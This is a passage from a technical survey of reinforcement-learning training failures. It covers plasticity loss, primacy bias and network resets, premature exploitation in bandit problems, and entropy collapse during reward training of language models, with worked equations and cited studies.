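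The first part keeps the new weights near the old ones, to preserve what the network has learned. The constraint makes every singular value equal to 1, which is close to what good random initial weights provide. The exact solution is $W(W^\top W)^{-1/2}$. Computing it directly is slow for large matrices, so FIRE first divides $W$ by its overall size and then repeats a simple update,

$$X \leftarrow 1.5X - 0.5\,XX^\top X$$

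This turns each singular value $s$ into $1.5s - 0.5s^3$. A value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999. Smaller values take longer, and 0.05 reaches only about 0.37 after five rounds. But Han and colleagues found that five rounds were enough for good results. The procedure adds less than 1% to training time.

They also proved that weights which nearly satisfy the constraint limit the maximum curvature, keep the feature rank high and prevent large differences in activity between units. The proofs rely on simplifying assumptions, including standardized inputs and, for the curvature result, a fixed set of active units. The curvature result is only an upper bound, so it doesn't guarantee the useful curvature that Prakash and colleagues found missing in failing networks. The proofs do suggest that the symptoms often appear together because all of them can follow from badly stretched weight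 matrices.

The researchers applied FIRE between stages of image training and once at the midpoint of reinforcement learning. When image training started on 10% of the data, FIRE beat every alternative on two of three dataset and network pairings and came second to a more specialized reset on the third. It matched or beat full resets on three Atari games that are prone to plasticity loss, and also did well on a small language model. Continual backpropagation did poorly in the image tests, which measured accuracy on unseen images. A method that keeps a network able to fit its training data may do little for its accuracy on new data.

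FIRE's main limitation is that Han and colleagues tested it only where the network could keep training on its old data. Changing the singular values disturbs what the network has learned, and the network recovers by training on that data again. An agent that must learn from a stream of experience without storing it may not be able to use FIRE safely.

*The Dual Nature of Plasticity Loss in Deep Continual Learning* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) argues that plasticity loss comes in two contrasting types. If so, a method that repairs one type could easily fail to repair the other, which would help explain some of the conflicting results between studies.

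### General methods against specialized ones

Klein and colleagues compared about 50 methods and found that general regularization often beats methods designed specifically to preserve plasticity. For example, spectral normalization, which divides a weight matrix by its largest singular value, reduced the number of dormant units more than some methods that find and reset those units directly. Layer normalization appears in four of six successful agents and training methods that combine several repairs. Klein and colleagues recommend starting with spectral or layer normalization, and partially resetting the weights only if that is not enough.

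The comparison mostly uses final scores, which can be misleading. Layer normalization improves learning even when the task doesn't change, so an agent that uses it may score higher without having preserved more of its plasticity. Juliani and Ash tried to avoid this problem by measuring each agent against its own first-round performance, and several general methods still performed best.

General methods also fail in some settings. Layer normalization greatly helps a simulated dog learn to move, a task where the main problem is exploding gradients. But it makes agents worse at MetaWorld, a set of robot-arm tasks where weight growth is more severe. Researchers can't yet predict from the properties of a task whether an agent will lose plasticity or which method will help, so they have to test several.

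## Primacy bias: early experience that outweighs later evidence

An agent that trains too long on its first experiences may make poor use of what it sees later. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues named this problem primacy bias and defined it as a tendency to overfit early experience that "damages the rest of the learning process". They took the name from psychology, where people who hear a series of facts often generalize from the first few and pay less attention to the rest. Later researchers have confirmed the damage to learning but disputed whether overfitting causes it.

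### How a replay buffer favors old experience

Many agents store their experience in a replay buffer. Each entry, called a transition, records a state, the action taken, the reward and the next state. For each update, the agent draws a random batch of transitions and takes a gradient step on it. The buffer grows as the agent acts, so the agent trains on an early transition many more times than on a late one.

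Suppose the agent makes $\beta$ draws per step in the environment. At step $t$ the buffer holds $t$ transitions, so each draw picks a given one with probability $1/t$. By step $N$, the expected number of draws of transition $i$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[n_i] = \beta \sum_{t=i}^{N} \frac{1}{t} \approx \beta \ln\frac{N}{i}$$

Kang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Forget-and-Grow Strategy for Deep Reinforcement Learning Scaling in Continuous Control*, proved bounds on how often an agent draws each transition. If the agent draws one batch of 256 transitions per step for a million steps, it draws transition 1,000 about 1,770 times, transition 500,000 about 177 times and transition 900,000 about 27 times.

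The replay ratio is the number of gradient updates per environment step. DQN's original ratio was 0.25, but researchers often raise it to learn more from limited data, which matters when data comes from a slow or fragile robot. A higher ratio makes the agent take more gradient steps while it has seen very little, although it doesn't worsen the imbalance because it multiplies all the counts above equally. If training starts immediately, an agent with a ratio of 32 has taken 32,000 gradient steps by the time it has 1,000 transitions.

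### Training too hard on the first data

Nikishin and colleagues tested an extreme case with SAC (soft actor-critic), a common algorithm for controlling simulated robots. They let an agent collect 100 transitions in a four-legged running task, trained it on them for 100,000 updates, and then resumed normal training with one update per step. After almost a million new transitions, the agent still had not recovered. They repeated the experiment with eleven strengths of weight decay, and none helped.

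In the other main experiment, a fresh agent learned quickly from a failed agent's stored experience, which suggests that the problem was in the network rather than the data. Something similar happened in a task where the agent has to swing up a pole and gets no reward until the pole is nearly upright. One agent made no progress even though about 2% of its stored attempts had reached the goal. The same algorithm learned a nearly optimal policy when the researchers periodically reset part of the agent's network.

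### Resetting the network and keeping the data

Nikishin and colleagues periodically reset some or all of a network's layers to new weights, depending on the algorithm. For SAC, they reset all layers every 200,000 steps. For SPR, an Atari agent with five layers, they reset only the last layer every 20,000 steps, because resetting the whole network noticeably hurt performance.

Resets improved SPR's average scores on Atari 100k, a set of 26 games that allows only 100,000 steps of play in each. On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is human level, the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the results, rose from 0.38 to 0.48. The ordinary mean rose from 0.58 to 0.91, but over half of that gain came from a single game, Up n Down. Scores improved in 18 of the 26 games and fell in the other eight.

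On the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated robot tasks with a maximum score of 1,000, resets raised SAC's interquartile mean from 501 to 656. That compares the best setting with resets to the best without. The effect depended strongly on the replay ratio:

| Updates per step | SAC without resets | SAC with resets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 401 |
| 9 | 459 | 628 |
| 32 | 301 | 651 |
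| 128 | 149 | 584 |
| 256 | 39 | 520 |

Resets may have hurt performance at one update per step, although the confidence intervals overlap widely. They clearly helped at 32 or more updates per step. The ordinary agent did worse the more it trained on each piece of data, but the agent with resets beat the ordinary agent's best score while using 32 updates per step.

A reset discards the network's weights but keeps the replay buffer, so the agent can relearn quickly. The new network also starts with a large and varied buffer, whereas the original network made its first updates on a handful of transitions. When Nikishin and colleagues emptied the buffer at each reset, the agent had to learn almost from scratch. Restoring the weights from the start of training worked as well as drawing new ones, so the problem was not a bad initialization. Resetting only the optimizer's running averages made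 almost no difference.

### What a reset costs

The dip in performance after each reset does little harm in a simulation, but a real robot could fall over or injure someone before the reset network has been retrained on the replay buffer. Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023) report in *Sample-Efficient and Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning via Reset Deep Ensemble Agents* that, on tasks that also penalize unsafe behavior, plain resets led to prohibitively high penalties during training. They instead keep several networks and reset one at a time.

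*AltNet* (Maheshwari, Raisbeck and da Silva, 2025) never lets an untrained network act. One network acts while the other learns from a shared buffer. At fixed intervals, the agent gives the acting network new weights and the two swap roles. With four updates per step, this agent averaged 617 over all of training on four robot tasks, compared with 565 for plain resets and 409 for SAC alone.

Resets also need a store of old data. When Maheshwari and colleagues cut the replay buffer from a million transitions to 400,000, their agent did noticeably worse. PPO keeps no replay buffer, and plain resets made its performance collapse on a simulated ant task. The twin networks avoided the collapse because the resting network learned from the acting network's latest data. Full resets would be even less practical for a language model, since reward training alone could hardly restore what the discarded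 layers had learned from pretraining.

Resetting only the least useful units is gentler, but it can still disrupt training. McCutcheon, Chatzaroulas and Fallah (2026), in *Calibrated Partial Resets*, trained a simulated ant with PPO for 400 million steps and changed the friction of the ground every 20 million. They compared methods that completely reset little-used units with one that moves them only part of the way back towards fresh weights. When a collapse was defined as a lasting drop of 4,000 points, each complete-reset method collapsed in over 40% of runs, while the partial method never did in 15 runs. Ordinary training without resets also collapsed in over 40% of runs, so the resets can't be the only cause. With a threshold of 10,000 points, two of the complete-reset methods never collapsed either.

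### Why resets may not be enough

Kang and colleagues argue that resets do not affect the imbalance in the buffer. They trained SAC with ten updates per step and seven resets, then measured the critic's error on transitions of different ages. Its error on the newest transitions still rose as training went on.

Their theorem overstates the imbalance after a reset, however, because it counts draws used to train weights that the agent has since discarded. If an agent draws one batch of 256 per step and resets at step 800,000 of a million, its new network draws each transition from before the reset about 57 times and transition 900,000 about 27 times. The ratio is about two to one, whereas without the reset the agent would draw transition 1,000 about 65 times as often as transition 900,000. Replay imbalance may still contribute to the errors, but it seems too small to explain them fully.

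Kang and colleagues reduce the imbalance by giving transition $i$ a sampling weight that falls with age:

$$w_i = \max\left(\tau, (1-\epsilon)^{t-i}\right)$$

With their values of $\epsilon = 0.0001$ and $\tau = 0.1$, the weight falls to 37% after 10,000 steps and reaches its floor of 10% after about 23,000. The floor is there because performance suffered in practice when old experience disappeared altogether. Combining this weighted sampling with a critic that gained layers during training raised final scores by 53% on one task and 27% on another, compared with resets alone. Those figures don't separate the effect of the sampling from that of the extra layers. *Debiased Model-based Representations for Sample-efficient Continuous Control* (2026) proposes a related scheme that favors transitions both recent and poorly predicted.

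### Overfitting or runaway value estimates

In *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment of overtraining on early data and explained the result differently. They trained SAC for 25,000, 50,000 or 100,000 updates on 1,000 transitions from a task in which a simulated finger spins an object. More updates delayed later learning for longer, but agents could often still learn. Nikishin and colleagues had seen no recovery, though they used a different task and a tenth as many transitions.

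During the overtraining, the critic's value estimates grew far beyond any reward the agent could earn. To compute a target, the critic estimates the value of the action the actor would take next. If the buffer doesn't contain that action, no data can correct an overestimate, which then feeds into the next target. Hussing and colleagues tested this by forcing the actor to stay close to actions in the buffer. The estimates still grew, but much less.

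These agents' value estimates were badly wrong even for the transitions they had trained on. Overfitting describes this poorly, because an agent that had merely overfitted would have accurate values for those transitions. Hussing and colleagues then divided the critic's final features by their length, $f(x) = x/\|x\|$, so that the earlier layers could no longer produce huge values. With this change, an agent that had made 100,000 updates on its early data began to learn immediately afterward.

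The change also helped in normal training. With eight updates per step, the normalized agent matched the average score that resets alone achieved with 32. On tasks with a simulated dog, agents with resets alone did no better than random, while the normalized agent learned well with one update per step. A reset can't help much if the agent has never found behavior that earns reward, because the buffer then contains little worth relearning. Still, with 32 updates per step, combining resets with normalization gave the best average scores. Runaway estimates are therefore a major cause of failure at high replay ratios, but probably not the only one.

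Klein and colleagues describe a wider shift from explanations based on early overfitting to causes that researchers can measure inside the network, such as dead units and growing weights. They also doubt that high replay ratios are the root cause of plasticity loss, since ordinary DQN-type agents suffer it on Phoenix and Space Invaders without them. They think high ratios amplify the problem.

### Is primacy bias a separate failure?

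Early data can do lasting harm without making a network any harder to train. Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, trained an image classifier on half of a dataset until it stopped improving, then continued on the whole dataset, which is called warm-starting. They compared this network with one trained on the whole dataset from random weights. Both reached the highest possible accuracy on the training images, and the warm-started network got there faster. But it was less accurate on new images, scoring 74.4% against 78.0% with the Adam optimizer and 51.7% against 56.2% with plain gradient descent.

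Ash and Adams found that early training can reduce later accuracy even in image classification, where there is no reward, exploration or value estimate that could diverge. They trained a network on a random half of the photographs, so the early data was not misleading, and then on the full set. Even a few passes through the first half left the network less accurate than one trained on the full set from the start. The size of the gap depended on the task, and it almost vanished on an easier set of house-number pictures when the network was trained with the Adam optimizer. Other learning rates and batch sizes could also close the gap, but training then took as long as starting afresh, and the final weights bore little relation to those from the first stage. Shrinking all the weights and adding a little noise when the new data arrived was a remedy that took less computation.

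Conversely, the network described earlier that memorized random digit labels lost plasticity without having overfitted its first tasks. Lyle, Sokar and colleagues therefore separate the two problems. They use "loss of plasticity" for a network that becomes less able to reduce its training loss, and "primacy bias" for one whose early data makes it generalize worse on later tasks. Maheshwari and colleagues instead treat both as aspects of the same decline.

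The disagreement is partly about the definition of plasticity. Primacy bias is a separate failure only if plasticity means the ability to fit training data, one of the two senses described earlier. The distinction still matters in practice because a probe that measures only training loss would not have detected the warm-started network's problem. The distinction also suggests that the original experiments combined two problems. Warm-starting shows a real but moderate effect of early data, whereas the complete failures of overtrained SAC agents probably resulted more from runaway value estimates.

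### Pretraining as early experience

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, extend the term to language models, with pretraining as the early experience. They first tested the idea by training a small network to recognize handwritten digits, some common and others rare. They then trained it further with a reward for each correct answer and measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. Pass@k eventually fell in pretrained networks, even when the reward training concentrated on rare digits, but not in a network that started from random weights. The more uneven the pretraining data, the longer the network took to learn the rare digits.

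In language models, Nguyen and colleagues found that RLVR changed the internal features much less than SFT did, but this doesn't show that the models were unable to change. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter model only on hard mathematics problems, it kept getting better at problems the original model had never solved, while gradually forgetting easier ones. Pretraining seems to have slowed its learning on hard problems without preventing it. This is also a looser use of "primacy bias" than the original one, because no replay buffer kept repeating the early data.

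## Premature exploitation: agents that stop gathering the evidence they need

Premature exploitation is a problem with an agent's data, and it is easiest to see in the multi-armed bandit, where an agent repeatedly chooses among several options, called arms. Each arm gives a random reward with a fixed average that the agent doesn't know. The agent only has to keep a table of the average reward it has observed from each arm.

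Suppose that two arms give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.5 and 0.6, and otherwise give 0. A greedy agent tries each arm once, then always plays the arm with the higher average reward so far. With probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, the worse arm gives 1 on its first try and the better arm gives 0. The better arm's average is then 0, while the worse arm's average drifts towards 0.5 but stays above 0 because the arm has already given a 1. The agent therefore never tries the better arm again, and it loses an average of 0.1 per step.

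The agent can also get stuck on the worse arm if both arms fail at first, which has a probability of 0.2 as well. It then picks between them at random until one succeeds, and stays with that one. The worse arm succeeds first in 45% of these cases. Counting both ways of getting stuck, the agent ends up on the worse arm 29% of the time.

The agent's learning rule keeps working even after the agent gets stuck. If someone gave a stuck agent 100 results from the better arm, about 60 would be payouts, the agent's average for that arm would rise to about 0.59, and it would switch immediately.

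### What being stuck costs

Researchers measure the cost of poor choices by regret, a notion that Robbins introduced in 1952, according to *Learning the distribution with largest mean* (2017). Regret is the reward an agent can expect to lose, over $T$ steps, compared with always playing the best arm:

$$R(T) = \sum_i \Delta_i \, \mathbb{E}[N_i(T)]$$

Here $\Delta_i$ is the gap between the best arm's average and arm $i$'s, and $N_i(T)$ is the number of times the agent plays arm $i$. In the example, greedy play has a regret of at least 0.29 × 0.1 = 0.029 per step, or about 290 over 10,000 steps. This regret is linear, so the average loss per step never shrinks to zero. The regret of good algorithms grows only like $\log T$. Lai and Robbins showed in 1985 that an algorithm that does well on every such problem can't improve on this rate, because it has to keep checking the arms that look worse.

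Greedy play doesn't always fail. In *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) worked out when it does if the agent knows in advance which combinations of payoffs are possible. The answer depends on whether there is a decoy, a possible combination that matches the truth about some inferior arm but makes that arm the best. In the example, payoffs of 0.5 and 0.4 are a decoy for 0.5 and 0.6, because the agent can't tell the two apart however often it plays the first arm. If the agent knew that the payoffs added up to 1.1, there would be no decoy, since learning that one arm pays 0.5 would reveal that the other pays 0.6. For any finite set of possibilities, they proved that greedy play has logarithmic regret if there is no decoy. If there is one, greedy play can get stuck on the inferior arm forever, though the probability may be very small.

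Varied circumstances can also replace deliberate exploration. If a doctor's patients differ enough, a treatment that looks worse on average still looks best for some of them, so the doctor keeps using it and learning about it. *A Smoothed Analysis of the Greedy Algorithm for the Linear Contextual Bandit* (2018) proves that greedy play has low regret in such problems.

Exploration also sacrifices reward. To tell the two arms in the example apart with reasonable confidence, an agent would need to try each about 200 times, and the 200 tries of the worse arm would lose it 20 in reward. That is worthwhile over 10,000 steps but makes no sense over 100, because even an agent that always played the worse arm would lose only 10 in that time.

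### An agent that explores optimally can also stop learning

An agent can weigh these costs correctly and still never learn which action is best. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, showed this for a seller who doesn't know how demand depends on price. He treated each possible price as an arm and found that a seller who follows the best possible policy may never learn which price is best. Economists call this incomplete learning, and later work extended the result to many arms and more general payoffs.

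The best policy in such problems uses the Gittins index. The agent starts with a probability distribution over what each arm might pay, and it discounts later rewards by a factor $\gamma$ per step. The index of an arm is the highest average reward per unit of discounted time that the agent could expect from playing it and stopping at a well-chosen moment:

$$G = \max_{\tau \geq 1} \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1} \gamma^t r_t\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1} \gamma^t\right]}$$

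The maximum is over stopping rules $\tau$, which may depend on the results so far. An unfamiliar arm has an index above its expected payoff, because the agent can keep playing if the arm turns out well and stop if it doesn't. Gittins and Jones proved in 1974 that always playing the arm with the highest index is optimal. *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials* (2015) calls this a landmark, because the agent can evaluate each arm separately instead of planning for every combination of results. The theorem requires the arms to be independent and to change only when played.

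An invented example shows how an optimal agent stops learning. One arm always pays 0.5. The other is equally likely to be good, paying 1 with probability 0.6, or bad, paying 1 with probability 0.3. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the uncertain arm is worth trying even though its expected payoff is only 0.45, because a run of early successes would justify staying with it. Let $q$ be the agent's current probability that the arm is good. Compared with the safe arm, one more try gains at most

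$$q\,(0.1 + 0.9) - (1-q) \times 0.2$$

The 0.1 is the immediate gain if the arm is good, the 0.9 is the discounted value of the same gain at every later step, and the 0.2 is the immediate loss if the arm is bad. This estimate overstates the value of trying the arm, because it assumes that a single try would reveal whether the arm is good. Even so, it is negative once $q$ falls below 1/6. Each failure multiplies the odds that the arm is good by 0.4/0.7, so three failures in a row reduce $q$ from 0.5 to 0.16. The agent then stays with the safe arm, learns nothing new from it, and so never tries the other arm again.

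A good arm fails three times in a row with probability 0.4³, or 6.4%, so the optimal agent abandons a good arm at least that often. If $\gamma$ is 0.99, it takes seven failures in a row, which have probability 0.16%. A more patient agent is less likely to give up on a good arm, but some risk remains with any discounting. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019) notes that Kelly proved in 1981 that the risk disappears without discounting.

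Whether this counts as damage is debatable. A greedy agent ignores the value of information, so over a long enough run it does badly even by its own objective. The Gittins agent, however, maximizes expected discounted reward, which sometimes means abandoning a good arm, and it doesn't lose any plasticity by doing so.

Whether stopping exploration early is harmful depends on whose objective is used to judge it. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward 50 steps away is worth about 0.5% of the same reward now. If designers chose that factor to make training easier but care about total reward, the agent will stop exploring too soon for their purposes. The agent can also go wrong if an arm improves after the agent has stopped trying it, a case the theorem excludes. But settling on the wrong option doesn't by itself show that an agent's training went wrong.

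### How policy gradients commit to an action

Policy-gradient methods, which include PPO and the algorithms used in RLHF, keep no table of averages. They adjust the probabilities of actions directly. In the simplest version, each action $a$ has a number $\theta_a$, and the softmax formula $\pi(a) = e^{\theta_a} / \sum_j e^{\theta_j}$ turns these numbers into probabilities. After taking action $A$ and receiving reward $r$, the agent updates every number:

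$$\theta_a \leftarrow \theta_a + \eta \left(\mathbf{1}[a = A] - \pi(a)\right)(r - b)$$

In this update, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $b$ is a baseline that the algorithm subtracts from the reward. The expected change in $\theta_a$ is $\eta\,\pi(a)$ times the difference between the action's average reward and the policy's. If an excellent action has a probability of 0.001, the agent rarely samples it, so $\theta_a$ rises very slowly.

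The factor $\pi(a)$ slows learning even when the algorithm uses the exact gradient instead of estimating it from samples. In *Escaping the Gravitational Pull of Softmax*, Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) proved that progress in this setting depends heavily on the starting point. In *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2021) constructed problems with many states in which the number of steps becomes extremely large, even from a favorable start.

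The natural policy gradient removes the factor by dividing each reward by the probability of the action that earned it. This is much faster with exact gradients, but with sampled actions the agent can settle on a bad action and never leave it. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this in *Beyond variance reduction*, using two arms with fixed rewards of 1 and 0 and a baseline of −1. Subtracting −1 turns the worse arm's reward of 0 into +1, so each time the agent chose that arm, it became more likely to choose it again. The share of runs that settled on the worse arm rose with the learning rate, from 5% to 14% to 22% (100 runs of 200 steps).

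A higher baseline makes this kind of commitment less likely, because a mediocre reward then lowers the probability of the action that earned it. Researchers usually choose baselines to reduce noise in the gradient, but Chung and colleagues found a three-armed problem in which the baseline that reduces it most can lead the agent to settle on a worse arm. With a noisier baseline, the agent is certain to find the best arm. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) shows that the most common baseline, the policy's own average reward, can also make the natural policy gradient converge to the best policy, though the proof assumes rewards without noise.

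*Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) explains such failures by supposing that an algorithm samples the same action at every step. Under the natural policy gradient, the combined probability of all other actions would then shrink exponentially. Its sum over all future steps would be finite, so there is a real chance that the agent never tries another action. Under the plain softmax gradient, the probability would shrink only about as fast as $1/t$. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite, so the agent is certain to try another action eventually.

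An action's committal rate is the largest $\alpha$ for which the other actions' probability shrinks at least as fast as $1/t^\alpha$. It is 1 for plain softmax policy gradient and infinite for natural policy gradient. If the rate exceeds 1 for any inferior action, the algorithm isn't certain to find the best one. An algorithm that commits as fast to some inferior action as to the best one can be certain to find the best action or have a chance of converging faster than $1/t$, but not both. This result also assumes that rewards are positive and noise-free, and that choosing the best action at every step raises its probability at least as much as any other sequence of choices would.

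Mei and colleagues suggest that the trade-off explains why practical algorithms such as PPO can succeed with one random seed and fail with another, since PPO derives from the natural policy gradient. This is plausible but unproved. PPO also limits each update and uses a baseline, both of which may reduce the risk.

### Certain to succeed eventually, but perhaps not in time

*Small steps no more* (2025) proves that in a bandit with noisy, bounded rewards, the plain softmax gradient converges to the best arm with probability 1 at any constant learning rate, provided that no two arms have the same average reward. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) extends this to policies that compute $\theta$ from features of the actions, under conditions on those features.

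The guarantee concerns an unlimited number of steps, and convergence may take far longer than any real training run. *Does Stochastic Gradient really succeed for Bandits?*, by Baudry, Johnson and colleagues, shows that the growth of regret depends critically on the learning rate $\eta$. With two arms, regret is logarithmic if $\eta$ is slightly below the gap $\Delta$ between the arms' mean rewards. If $\eta$ is above the gap, regret on some problems grows at least about as fast as $T^{1-\Delta/\eta}$. With a gap of 0.1 and a learning rate of 1, that is $T^{0.9}$, nearly linear. A few unlucky results from the better arm can reduce its probability so much that the agent probably won't try it again within $T$ steps. In simulations, most runs either converged to the better arm or kept undersampling it until the end.

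More arms make the problem harder. In *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, Lattimore (2026) studied a continuous-time approximation with one best arm, one slightly worse arm and many much worse ones. The policy quickly shifts probability away from the bad arms, but which of the top two receives most of it depends on chance. Over the horizon he considered, regret is linear unless the learning rate is about $\Delta^2$ or less, or 0.01 for a gap of 0.1.

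*A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) proves logarithmic regret for the ordinary step-by-step algorithm if the learning rate is small enough. With ten arms, 10,000 steps, a smallest gap of 0.1 and a largest gap of 1, the proof requires a rate of about 0.000007. At that rate, no $\theta$ could change by more than about 0.07 over the whole run, so the agent would still be choosing arms almost at random.

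*Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits* (Jia and Ouyang, 2026) allows larger learning rates, proportional to the gap divided by the number of arms. But its bound includes a constant that grows exponentially with the number of arms, which is presumably why it doesn't contradict Lattimore's negative result. So far, the proofs show that plain softmax won't stay stuck forever, but they give little assurance that it will escape within a training run of realistic length when there are many possible actions.

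### The same trap in human learning

People can make the same mistake. Someone who has a bad meal at a good restaurant may never go back and learn that the meal was unusual, while someone who has a good meal at a bad restaurant will return and be disappointed. Experience therefore corrects overestimates of an option, but underestimates persist. Psychologists use the term "learning trap" for a false belief that keeps people from gathering the evidence that would correct it.

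Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat burned by sitting on a hot stove won't sit on a cold one either. They proposed it to explain why people and organizations seem averse to risk and change, without assuming that they dislike either. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extended the theory to learners who sample an option less when it looks worse, rather than avoiding it completely.

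### Ways to keep exploring

Optimism means acting as if each arm were as good as the evidence reasonably allows. The best-known method, UCB (upper confidence bound), adds a bonus to each arm's average, such as $\sqrt{2 \ln t / N_i}$, where $N_i$ is the number of times the agent has tried the arm and $t$ is the total number of tries. In the example, the better arm has failed once, so its average is 0, but its bonus grows while the agent tries the worse arm. The agent returns to the better arm after five tries of the worse one, even if the worse arm has succeeded every time.

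UCB achieves logarithmic regret, but it never stops trying arms that look bad. It also needs to count how often it has tried each arm, which is difficult when a neural network faces situations that rarely repeat exactly.

A milder form of optimism starts each arm with imaginary successes. Zhou, Li and Wang (2026), in *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits*, let the agent play greedily on the score

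$$\frac{S_i + \alpha}{N_i + \beta}$$

where $S_i$ is the number of successes. With $\alpha = \beta = 2$, the better arm's score after its first failure is 2/3 instead of 0. The worse arm's score starts at 1 and falls towards 0.5, so the agent will almost certainly return to the better arm. It can still get stuck after a longer run of bad luck. Zhou and colleagues found that the expected loss from getting stuck shrinks exponentially as $\alpha$ and $\beta$ grow together, while the cost of giving up slowly on bad arms rises. With well-chosen values, the method matched or beat the leading alternatives over limited horizons.

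Posterior sampling, also called Thompson sampling, keeps a probability distribution for each arm's payoff. At each step, the agent draws one value from each distribution and plays the arm with the highest draw. If it starts with all payoffs equally likely, then after one failure of the better arm and one success of the worse, it still has a 1 in 6 chance of trying the better arm next. The agent automatically explores less as the distributions narrow. The distributions are easy to compute for two arms, but for a large neural network they can usually only be approximated.

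A simpler method is forced exploration, in which the agent acts at random a fixed share of the time, whatever its estimates. If that share is 10% in the example, half of the random choices fall on the worse arm, which adds about 50 to the regret over 10,000 steps even after the agent has identified the better one. Regret still grows linearly, but it is far below the 290 or more from greedy play. Gradually reducing the share avoids linear growth but requires a suitable schedule. For the natural policy gradient, Chung and colleagues proved that sampling every action with a sufficiently large probability, and correcting the updates accordingly, makes the policy converge to the best action. A related approach rewards the policy for high entropy, which is also a common measure of exploration in language models.

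Researchers can also train several agents independently and keep the best one. Five runs take five times the computation, but if each has a 22% chance of getting stuck, all five get stuck only about 0.05% of the time. Mei and colleagues proved that the number of runs needed grows only logarithmically as the acceptable risk of failure shrinks.

Outside a simulation, somebody has to bear the consequences of each exploratory action. Slivkins and colleagues note that when an online service tries an inferior option on a user, that user gets a worse result, while later users get most of the benefit from what the service learns. This is one reason companies may prefer greedy systems despite their regret.

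## Entropy collapse: policies that stop trying alternatives

A language model can stop exploring in much the same way as the bandit agent that settles on one arm. It writes an answer one token at a time, and at each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. In reward training it learns from answers that it samples itself, so an answer that has become very improbable hardly ever appears and can't earn a reward. Policy entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probabilities:

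$$H(s) = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

Here $s$ is the text so far and $a$ is a possible next token. With natural logarithms, entropy is measured in nats. If a model gives three tokens the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, its entropy is 0.80 nats. It would be 1.10 if all three were equally likely and 0 if one were certain. The exponential of the entropy is an effective number of options, about 2.2 for the 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 split.

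Researchers usually report token entropy, the average of $H(s)$ over all positions in a batch of sampled answers. In entropy collapse, this average falls to near zero during training.

### Why rewarding good answers lowers entropy

The model computes a number $z_a$, called a logit, for each token, and the softmax formula turns the logits into probabilities. If an update changes the logits by small amounts $\Delta z_a$, each probability changes by about $\pi(a)(\Delta z_a - \overline{\Delta z})$, where $\overline{\Delta z}$ is the average change weighted by $\pi$. Putting this into the definition of entropy gives

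$$\Delta H \approx -\sum_a \pi(a)\left(\Delta z_a - \overline{\Delta z}\right)\log \pi(a) = -\mathrm{Cov}_{a \sim \pi}\left(\log \pi(a), \Delta z_a\right)$$

So entropy falls when training raises the logits of tokens that were already likely. In the example, an increase of 0.5 in a single logit has opposite effects depending on which token receives it:

| Change | New probabilities | Entropy | Covariance estimate |
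|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.80 | – |
| Common token's logit + 0.5 | 0.79, 0.14, 0.07 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Rare token's logit + 0.5 | 0.66, 0.19, 0.15 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

*The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies this formula to reward training. The plain policy gradient changes each token's logit by $\eta\,\pi(a)A(a)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and the advantage $A(a)$ is how much more reward the token leads to than the policy's average. Entropy therefore falls when likely tokens also tend to have high advantages, which is usual for a pretrained model. If only a rare token earns a reward, entropy rises at first, then falls as training continues to reward that token after it has become likely. When a problem has one best answer, a policy that keeps improving ends up with low entropy whether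 that answer was likely or rare at the start.

Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* that penalizing a token also changes entropy, raising it if the token was likely and lowering it if the token was unlikely. When they trained a model only on its correct answers, entropy collapsed quickly, but it stayed high when they trained the model only on its wrong answers.

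The formula works well when researchers measure the logits directly. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) compared successive checkpoints from 11 training runs, and the covariance predicted the direction of the entropy change in 42 of 44 cases. Cui and colleagues' shortcut, which uses advantages in place of measured logit changes, is much less reliable. Hao and colleagues found that its correlation with the entropy change at individual positions was only 0.04 to 0.08, against 0.61 to 0.72 for their own estimate. They attribute this to the shortcut's assumption that entropy is about the same across the prompts in a batch.

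### Performance that seems to be paid for with entropy

Cui and colleagues trained 11 base models, ranging from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and code without an entropy bonus or a KL penalty. On average, 73% of the drop in entropy and 76% of the performance gain came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps. By step 800, both figures were above 93%, so the last two thirds of training improved performance very little.

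A simple curve fitted the relationship between validation performance $R$ and entropy $H$ in all their runs:

$$R = -a\exp(H) + b$$

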